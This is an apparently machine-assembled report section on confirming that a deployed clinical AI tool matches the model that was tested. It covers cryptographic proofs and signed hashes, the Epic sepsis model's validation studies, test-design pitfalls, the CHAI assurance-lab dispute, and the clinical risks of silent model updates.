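A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without anyone having to trust a chipmaker. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. For each answer, the owner's computer generates a proof that a model with those weights produced that output from the given input. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights.

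Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Suppose the hypothetical hospital used such a model to write one summary per admission, with the chart and summary together totaling 4,096 tokens. Proving all 10,000 summaries would cost about $640 a year and occupy one GPU for about 257 hours.

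At that price, the main obstacle is information leakage rather than cost. Each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, a number the hypothetical hospital would reach in two years of summaries. For now, Sable is suitable for models whose weights are already public.

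Sable's proofs apply to a modified copy of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary arithmetic on a GPU can give slightly different results from one run to the next. In a standard text test with an older 32-billion-weight model, the copy's first choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two question-and-answer benchmarks, copies of newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Because the copy is a different model, a hospital that wanted these proofs would have to run the copy, and the tester would have to test it.

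Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. It can handle a model with 400 billion weights, more than the 235 billion in the model Yuksel's hospital runs. It processes about 111 tokens per second on one high-end GPU. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the reply, and FlashProve also uses a whole-number copy of the model.

Song's FlashProve-Next is an attempt to prove a model's computation as companies normally run it. The provider's computer records the calculation, and the proof then covers a random sample of its parts. Under the default settings, a reply can pass even if the faulty parts make up almost half of the computing work. Song chose that limit to catch providers that switch to a cheaper model, which would make nearly all of the computation wrong. The limit would be far too loose to rule out smaller faults in a clinical tool.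 Lowering it to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computing work. Song's full timing is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, which took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

### What hospitals use today

Hospital computers already verify digital signatures when they install software updates or connect to secure websites. Signed AI models are also in commercial use. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, using the OMS format. A hospital that downloads one of these models can verify its signature, but the signature covers the model, not a clinical test report.

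Tools designed for medicine are less mature. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for AI in medical imaging, proposed a "model passport" that would stay with a model throughout its life and record its current version, release dates and risks. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues built one for ProCAncer-I, a European project on prostate cancer, and described it in *AI Model Passport* (2025). Their tool automatically records the versions of the data, code and settings as researchers train a model, and gives the finished model an identity that others can verify. They demonstrated it on a model that outlines prostate lesions on MRI scans.

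Several institutions in the project have used this passport while developing models, but it did not yet monitor models in clinical use, and only project members could get its code. The heart-failure passport from Sinaci and colleagues has public code, but its sample model was still undergoing validation.

Medical researchers discuss trusted hardware mainly as a way to protect privacy. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare uses, recommends it to hide patient data from cloud staff while a model processes it. The same hardware could attest to the model's identity, but the review discusses it in terms of confidentiality.

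No hospital appears to have published an account of checking a clinical AI tool's signed test report against the hashes of the files it runs. There is also no documented case of a hospital using attestation or zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that the tested model is the one serving patients. Some hospitals may run such checks privately. Of the four kinds of evidence, a signed statement listing hashes is the strongest that a committee could now reasonably request from any vendor, because the tools are free and the vendor needs no special hardware.

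### Verifying the hypothetical hospital's evidence

Suppose the hospital's committee asks for such a statement about its sepsis alert. The vendor, which ran the tests itself, resends the test report with a signed list of hashes and a timestamp of 2 March 2026. It also answers the committee's earlier question about which file the name "sepsis-current" refers to. All values below are hypothetical, and the table shows only the first eight characters of each hash.

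| Check | Signed statement | What the hospital finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Vendor's signature | Valid under the public key in the contract | Pass |
| Revocation | Not applicable | Key and report both still current | Pass |
| Report | 5e10c7a2 | 5e10c7a2, computed by the hospital | Pass |
| Weights | 9b41f06d | c27d83e9, supplied by the vendor | **Fail** |

The hypothetical hospital's IT staff first check the signature using the public key that the vendor supplied with the contract, not the one attached to the email, and find that it is valid. They then hash the PDF on the committee's shared drive, and the hash matches the one in the statement. The committee now knows that the report showing 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is the one the vendor issued, with no figures changed.

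The weights do not match. The vendor tested the snapshot of 10 February, whose hash begins with 9b41f06d. The vendor replied that "sepsis-current" has pointed to a different file since 18 June. The signature is still valid, and the report still accurately describes the February model, but the hypothetical hospital has no test results for the model that has been scoring its patients since June.

The committee found this out only because the vendor answered honestly. The model runs on the vendor's servers, so the hospital could not compute the second hash itself. If a vendor employee had copied 9b41f06d from the test report without looking at the server, all four checks would have passed. The hypothetical hospital would need an attestation from the server to catch that.

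## What a valid signature does not prove

Suppose the vendor moves the hypothetical hospital back to the February model, and the hospital resets its alert threshold to 0.60. Every hash now matches, so the committee knows that the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity came from the model it is running, but those figures may not hold for its own patients. The signature on the report would still be valid if the vendor had tested the tool on unusual patients, defined sepsis in a way that suited the model, or used too few cases.

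### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example of this problem is a sepsis alert from Epic Systems. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record system. Epic released the first version of the alert in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

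The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI.

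#### The Michigan test

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model at their own hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
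| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value was 12%. At the hypothetical hospital, a tool with that sensitivity and specificity would catch about 165 of the 500 sepsis cases instead of 400, and would raise about 1,600 false alerts instead of 950.

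Doctors and nurses had already spotted many of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic could therefore have signed its information sheet in good faith, and every hospital could have verified the signature, without learning that the model would miss two-thirds of Michigan's cases.

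#### Epic's reply

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning a hospital should do before launch. It argued that the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

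Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alerts. But a higher threshold would have missed even more sepsis cases, and it could not have improved the AUROC, which covers every threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's alerts.

The company also cited an earlier study in the model's favour, which had found 86% sensitivity and 81% specificity at a threshold of 5 across 11,512 hospital stays. But the study identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, so it shared one of the weaknesses Singh had criticised.

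#### Alerts after treatment had begun

The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis therefore raises the patient's score, and the model then appears to predict something the doctor already knows. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They calculated the results three times and counted fewer of the model's scores each time:

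| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was no more informative than picking patients at random, since about 5% of all stays involved sepsis. The test is strict, because Kamran and colleagues counted a blood culture or lactate measurement as a sign of treatment, and a doctor may order either without being sure of sepsis. Even so, a report that gave only the first row would make the model look good, and all its figures would be correct.

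The model also performed poorly elsewhere. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments in Texas. Its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they found the alert threshold at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

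| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the first version at all four sites. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But 74% to 87% of the new version's alerts were still false.

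The thresholds are the most useful row for a committee. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. All four health systems had also retrained the model on their own patients before launch, so "version 2" was four models with different parameters, and a signed report on Emory's model would not describe Michigan's.

The last row of the table covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model cannot help them, it reached 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

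Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Choices that change a test result

A tester can change a model's score considerably without touching the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, over 198,494 hospital visits. They then compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

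| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's quality measure (SEP-1) | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| The usual research definition (Sepsis-3) | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| The CDC's surveillance definition | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully report any of the three. The choice of patients mattered even more. In about 68% of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and most of these patients were easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among only the patients the emergency department admitted, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The hypothetical hospital's 10,000 patients are all admissions, so its committee would need the lower figure.

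In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated one model in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The common method gives each stay one score, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. By that method, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When the researchers instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

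The hourly method is closer to how nurses experience the tool, because they respond to alerts one at a time. But the drop may be larger than usual, since these hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. Wong and colleagues, whose sites had retrained theirs, found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged each score by what happened in the next four hours.

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, a common way of reducing alarms. The AUROC dropped to 0.53. The hypothetical hospital's 12-hour filter works in much the same way, so the committee needs a test with the filter switched on.

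Generative tools are often tested on tasks that have little to do with their clinical use. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, of which only 5% used real patient data. They also describe stress tests in which leading models answered medical questions correctly even after testers had removed critical information. A model that does this may be relying on familiar patterns in the questions, so its score is weak evidence that it will use the information in a real chart properly.

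### How common the condition is

The hypothetical hospital's positive predictive value of 30% reflects how few of its patients have sepsis. If *p* is the share of patients with the condition, which statisticians call prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Testers often include extra sepsis cases so that they have enough to measure sensitivity. Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical hospital's alert used a test set in which 20% of patients had sepsis, compared with 5% at the hospital. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both places, the results per 1,000 patients would be:

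| | Vendor's test set (20% sepsis) | Hypothetical hospital (5% sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |

The vendor could truthfully report that two-thirds of alerts were correct, while nurses at a hospital where the condition is less common might find that fewer than a third were. A committee can correct for this itself by putting its hospital's prevalence into the formula for positive predictive value.

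The corrected figure is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity also vary with the patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first Epic model that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

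Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom a tool classifies correctly, is even less useful for a rare condition. McKinney and colleagues point out that if 5% of cases are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate. At the hypothetical hospital, an alert that never went off would be 95% accurate but miss all 500 sepsis cases, while the working alert, which catches 400 of them, would be 89.5% accurate.

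### Too few cases

A test with no failures can seem more reassuring than it should. Suppose the hypothetical hospital is also considering a chart summariser, and a tester has checked 300 of its summaries, each for a different patient, without finding a serious error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 clean summaries would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

That is unlikely but possible, so at the usual 95% level of confidence the tester can rule out only rates above about 1%. The same reasoning works for any number of tests *n*. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for the error rate *p* gives a shortcut known as the rule of three:

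p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With one summary per admission, a 1% error rate would mean 100 serious errors a year at the hypothetical hospital. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 10 errors a year, the tester would need 3,000 summaries without a serious error. If the tester had found one serious error in the 300 summaries, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the charts are a random sample of those the tool will summarise. If the 300 summaries came from only 30 patients, ten from each, a tool that handled a patient's chart well once would probably do so all ten times. In the worst case, the test would amount to only 30 independent checks, and the limit would be about 10%. The limit is also higher for small groups within the test. If only 30 of 300 patients were on dialysis, finding no serious errors among them would still be consistent with a serious error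 rate of about 10% for dialysis patients.

### Test cases the developer has seen

A model can do well on a test because the cases were in its training data. McKinney and colleagues warn that language models may have learned from published case reports, which testers like to use because they are neat and complete. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, have the same problem once they are public. The developer may not have intended this or even know it happened.

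A cryptographically verified audit can prove which model was tested and what it scored, but that score can be a poor guide to how the model performs afterwards. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a model could pass such an audit with over 99% accuracy and yet score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

Test cases therefore have to be independent of both the model and its developer. Someone other than the developer should choose them, and the developer should not see them before the model is final. A matching hash for the test set shows which cases the tester used, but not who had seen them beforehand, so the committee has to ask about that separately.

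A hospital's own recent patients are a good source of independent test cases. The hypothetical hospital's vendor froze its model on 10 February, so it cannot have trained that model on anyone admitted after that date. Testers also need a supply of new cases because old ones lose their value if a vendor receives detailed results and uses them to improve the next version.

### Testers with a stake in the result

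The vendor of the hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert ran its own tests. It could get a flattering result without falsifying anything by choosing the definition of sepsis, the patients and the method of counting after seeing which combination scored best. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

Testers can limit this freedom by writing down their choices in advance, as McKinney and colleagues recommend. They can also sign and timestamp this plan before testing, in the same way as the final report, so a committee can check whether the two agree.

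An outside tester may also have a stake in the outcome if the vendor is paying for the test and could switch testers after a bad result. A committee should ask who paid, who chose the cases, and whether the vendor could have stopped publication. A vendor with that power could commission five tests and release only the best one, which can mislead even if the published report is entirely accurate.

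### The dispute over testing laboratories

In December 2023, leaders of CHAI, the coalition behind the governance playbooks, proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test health AI against agreed standards. Becker's Hospital Review summarised their argument that the labs would be a shared resource and that independent testing would reduce the possibility of bias. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI promised that all certified labs would follow the same standards, use diverse data and make their results public. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, talked of about 30 labs across the country.

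#### Shared or local testing

Cost is the strongest reason to share the work. Anderson recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Few small hospitals could afford that. Bielick and colleagues note that the hospitals least able to test AI tend to serve the patients most vulnerable to its failures.

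Small patient numbers also limit what a hospital can learn from its own testing. A hospital with a tenth of the hypothetical hospital's admissions would see only 50 sepsis cases a year. If it measured a sensitivity of 80%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A lab that pooled data from many hospitals could measure sensitivity much more precisely, and could do so before anyone bought the tool. The first Epic model had been on the market for about three years when the Michigan results appeared.

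Advocates of local validation argue that hospitals differ too much for one result to apply to all of them. IHI's *AI Governance*, which draws on discussions among leaders from ten healthcare organisations, calls assurance labs useful but warns that they can fall short if their test settings do not reflect the diversity of real patients and care. A lab also cannot find out whether a particular hospital's emergency department analyser reports lactate in the wrong units, or whether night-shift nurses there respond to the alerts.

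The Epic studies support both shared and local testing. A lab with data from a few hospitals would very likely have exposed the weakness of the first version. But no lab could have determined that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 for the second version and Emory needed 37, because the right threshold depended on each site's patients and its retrained model. Shared testing is therefore a good way to reject poor tools and spare hundreds of hospitals the same work, but a hospital that adopts a tool still needs at least a short silent run to set the threshold and check the data. Bielick and colleagues want public infrastructure to help hospitals with local testing, which would ease the burden on the smallest.

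#### Money and politics

CHAI never fully settled who would pay for the labs. In October 2024, about 80 people from its member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay for validation and how labs would disclose conflicts of interest. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, had pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, and one start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some companies shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee.

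Critics, including the investment firm a16z, objected that large companies such as Google and Microsoft could use CHAI to control which products reached the market. In June 2024, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against handing parts of its role to such a group. The following month, two federal health officials left their non-voting seats on CHAI's board.

In October 2025, two Trump administration officials, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA head Marty Makary, accused CHAI of acting like a regulator and ruled out public money for assurance labs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

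These objections are about who should control the testing. They are reasonable grounds for wanting competing or public labs, but they do not show that hospitals can do without independent tests.

#### What became of the labs

CHAI had already dropped the original plan by the time of O'Neill's criticism. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed early in 2025, when it became clear that hospitals wanted help monitoring tools after launch more than help testing them before purchase. CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025. It replaced the labs with "assurance resource providers", most of which are companies that sell software for managing AI.

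BeeKeeper AI, one of the new providers, works much like a lab. It tests heart-failure models from different vendors in a secure system, using patient data from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, Anderson argued that partnerships between companies and health systems would do the most to include health systems with fewer resources.

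The new arrangement gives developers more control over the results. CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* explains that a provider ensures the performance report meets parameters the model's developer has approved, and that publishing the results is optional. A developer may therefore be able to keep private a poor result that a hospital could have looked up under the original plan.

The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) allowed certified labs to put CHAI's logo on their test reports. In February 2026, CHAI began turning the certification scheme into a broader "Partner Program" and told providers to immediately stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. A committee may still come across an older report with the logo, but the logo does not prove that the tester holds any current certification.

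Other organisations have begun to address the gap, though few of them test products. URAC, an accreditation body, reviews how a developer or hospital manages AI, but not the tool itself. The Consumer Technology Association's standard for predictive health AI includes testing, but companies declare their own compliance and nobody checks it, Fierce Healthcare reports. The American Heart Association announced a laboratory for validating models in October 2025.

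*CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work. Anderson was speaking in December 2026 about state "sandboxes", programmes in which states let companies try out healthcare AI under supervision. Three years after CHAI proposed its network, a hospital committee still has no national laboratory where it can send a sepsis alert for testing.

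## How a mismatch between tested and deployed models changes clinical risk

From 18 June until the vendor restored the February model, the hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert ran on a model with no test results. Suppose the vendor now tests that June model at the threshold of 0.60 and finds 70% sensitivity and 93% specificity, compared with 80% and 90% for the February model. The June model's overall accuracy is higher, so the vendor could honestly call it an improvement, even though it would miss 50 more patients with sepsis a year.

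### From a changed component to a patient

A patient at the hypothetical hospital has a wound infection that is turning into sepsis. The February model would have scored her at 0.64, but the June model scores her at 0.57, just below the threshold. An alert would have brought a nurse to the bedside and probably a doctor, who might have ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. Without it, she waits until her next routine observations or until someone notices that she is confused. This could delay treatment by several hours, giving the infection more time to damage her organs.

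This sequence does not always end in harm. If her score had dropped from 0.90 to 0.83, the alert would still have gone off. A nurse might also have spotted the infection without the alert. In the Michigan test of Epic's first model, staff had already treated most of the sepsis patients the model flagged, so losing those alerts would probably have changed little. A lost alert posed more risk to the flagged patients whom staff had not yet treated.

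Errors in generated text can affect a patient much later. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to consultations and turns them into chart entries. One clinician noticed that it had attributed the psychiatric problems of a patient's father to the patient. The clinician could catch the mistake because they had heard the conversation, but another doctor reading the note a year later would have had no reason to doubt it. After the developers rewrote the prompt and switched speech-recognition services, complaints about this kind of error fell.

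Clinicians are most likely to catch errors that they can see and compare with something else, such as a wrong dose in a summary or an alert for a patient who is plainly well. They are less likely to notice a missing alert, because they have nothing to check.

Staff may also be relying on experience with the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines an update as compatible with a user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the tool and the old version was right. Suppose nurses at the hypothetical hospital have learned that the alert catches urinary infections well but often misses patients on steroids, which can mask a fever, so they check those patients themselves. If the June model is better with steroid patients and worse with urinary infections, the nurses are now double-checking the wrong group. Earlier research summarised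 in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) found that an update can raise a model's accuracy and still hurt users' trust and overall performance in this way.

Suppose, using made-up rates, that staff at the hypothetical hospital notice in time 70% of the sepsis cases the model misses. The February model misses 100 cases, so 30 patients get treatment late. If the June model misses the same 100 and 50 more, and staff notice the new ones at the same rate, 45 patients get treatment late. But if staff notice only 40% of the new ones, because they had come to rely on the alert for those patients, the number rises to 60. Misplaced trust would double the number of extra late treatments from 15 to 30. A silent update makes misplaced trust more likely because nobody tells the nurses to change their habits.

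### Weighing missed cases against false alerts

Over a full year, the two models would give these results:

| Hypothetical hospital, one year | February model | June model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 400 | 350 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 100 | 150 |
| False alerts | 950 | 665 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 34% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | 91.9% |

The June model does better on three of the five rows. To decide whether it is safer, the committee has to weigh 50 extra missed cases against 285 fewer false alerts. Let *m* be the average harm from a missed case and *f* the average harm from a false alert:

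change in expected harm = 50*m* − 285*f*

The general version, for *N* patients of whom a share *p* have the condition, is:

change in expected harm = N × [p × (old sensitivity − new sensitivity) × m + (1 − p) × (old specificity − new specificity) × f]

A positive result means the update does more harm than the version it replaced. For the hypothetical hospital, the break-even point is 285 ÷ 50 = 5.7, so the June model is worse if a missed case does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a false alert.

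| Harm of one missed case, compared with one false alert | Change in expected harm (one false alert = 1) | June model is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −235 | Better |
| 5.7 times | 0 | No different |
| 20 times | +715 | Worse |
| 100 times | +4,715 | Worse |

Overall accuracy improves because it counts every error equally, as in the first row of this table. Equal weights make little sense for sepsis, because a false alert usually takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary blood test or dose of antibiotics, while a missed case can be fatal. Even allowing for the missed cases that staff notice themselves, most clinicians would probably put the ratio well above 5.7. The same change in sensitivity and specificity could be welcome in a tool that flags a mild skin reaction.

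The break-even point also depends on how common the condition is. If 10% of the hypothetical hospital's patients had sepsis, the June model would miss 100 more sepsis cases and raise 270 fewer false alerts, for a break-even ratio of 2.7. If 2.5% had sepsis, the ratio would be 11.7. The same update could therefore be tolerable on a low-risk ward but harmful in intensive care.

One argument for the June model, which the formula ignores, is that nurses take alerts more seriously when fewer are false. If staff at the hypothetical hospital act on 80% of the February model's 400 correct alerts, they help 320 patients. The June model gives only 350 correct alerts, so staff would have to act on 91% of them to help as many. That seems unlikely, since about two-thirds of the June model's alerts would still be false. If staff already acted on more than 87.5% of the February model's correct alerts, switching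 to the June model would help fewer patients even if staff acted on every correct alert.

Lowering the alert threshold might recover some of the lost sensitivity. The June model may just give lower scores, in which case a threshold of, say, 0.55 could restore 80% sensitivity. To tell whether the model itself had become worse, the committee would need to know the specificity at that threshold.

### Different patients behind the same average

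An update can also leave sensitivity exactly where it was and still change which patients get an alert. Suppose another new version flags 400 of the hypothetical hospital's 500 sepsis cases, just as the February model does:

| Sepsis cases at the hypothetical hospital | New version alerts | New version stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February model alerts | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| February model stays silent | 60 | 40 | 100 |
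| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Both versions have 80% sensitivity, but 60 patients whom the old one caught would now go unflagged. With the same totals, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. For the June model, which flags only 350 cases, it would be between 50 and 150. Two test reports that give only sensitivity and specificity cannot establish this number. To find it, someone has to run both versions on the same patients and compare the results case by case.

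*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) gives a standard measure of how much an update preserves:

share kept = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Among the sepsis cases in the table, the share is 340 ÷ 400 = 85%. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) adds a second measure, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. Here it is 40 ÷ 100 = 40%, so the other 60% of the new version's misses are new. The second measure is useful when a model is very accurate, because the first can then be high even if nearly all the remaining errors are new.

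If 60 patients lose an alert and 60 similar patients gain one, total harm might not change. A committee could reasonably accept that exchange, but it is harder to accept if the patients who lose the alert have something in common, or if staff had learned to rely on the alert for them.

A 2026 experiment with two hospitals' records gives a striking example. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied models that predict, three hours after a patient arrives in the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. They updated the model in two ways. One was ordinary retraining on the same kinds of data, and the other also added laboratory results, which only some patients had by then. Each version put the 20% of visits with the highest risk on an alert list. The table shows what share of the patients who were later admitted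 made the list:

| | Ordinary retraining | Update with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, all admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| First hospital, those without results | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital, all admitted patients | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| Second hospital, those without results | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The update caught more patients overall at both hospitals, but almost stopped flagging those who had not yet been tested. In a typical test set at the first hospital, it flagged 38 of about 889 such patients, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. At the second hospital, flagging fell most in relative terms among Black patients without results, from 14.9% to 1.6%. Black patients were also the least likely to have results by the three-hour mark.

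Most of the loss at the first hospital came from the model learning that an untested patient is probably at lower risk. That is true on average, and the updated model's risk estimates for untested patients were closer to their actual admission rate than before. But these patients ranked below tested patients and dropped off the list. With a sepsis alert, the same pattern could reinforce itself, because nobody orders a lactate test for a patient who triggers no alert, and the patient's score stays low without the test.

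Among patients who were later admitted, the first hospital's update flagged about three more tested patients for every untested one it stopped flagging. The update therefore caught more patients overall, but an alert may do less for tested patients because doctors are already investigating them. Siddappa and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by reserving a fixed share of the list for untested patients. At the first hospital, this brought the catch rate for untested patients back to 18.7%, while the overall rate fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. The researchers ran all of this on past records, so it did not affect any patient's care.

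### What studies of changed components have found

#### New model versions

Shah and colleagues' study of Hyperscribe strongly supports updating. They ran seven versions of the tool on 823 cases and scored the resulting notes against clinician-written checklists. The first four versions, which differed mainly in their prompts and output structure, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth switched to the latest language models, and the median rose to about 95%. The weakest notes improved even more, with the 25th-percentile score rising from between 50% and 58% to about 81%.

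A hospital that had kept the older, fully tested models would have had worse notes. A change of model can also be harmless. In the sixth version, the developers sent simpler steps to smaller models, which cut costs by 20% to 30% with no measurable loss of quality.

Canvas Medical, the company behind the tool, led the study. The scores measure the quality of notes, not patient outcomes, and the medians and quartiles do not show how many of the 823 cases got worse. A hospital also cannot assume that every new release will bring such a gain. In *LiveClin* (2026), a test built from clinical cases, newer models were not reliably better at clinical reasoning.

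Updating a model can make its advice more dangerous. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately caused this by fine-tuning a small language model (training it further) on a narrow set of incorrect medical advice. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the share of replies that recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A control model fine-tuned on correct advice showed no significant change, so the incorrect advice caused the drop rather than the fine-tuning itself.

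That model had only 0.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in hospital products, and it was already failing to recommend urgent care for most of the prompts. A vendor might unknowingly train on wrong advice if it missed a batch of bad examples in its data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which even fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

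#### Prompts and context

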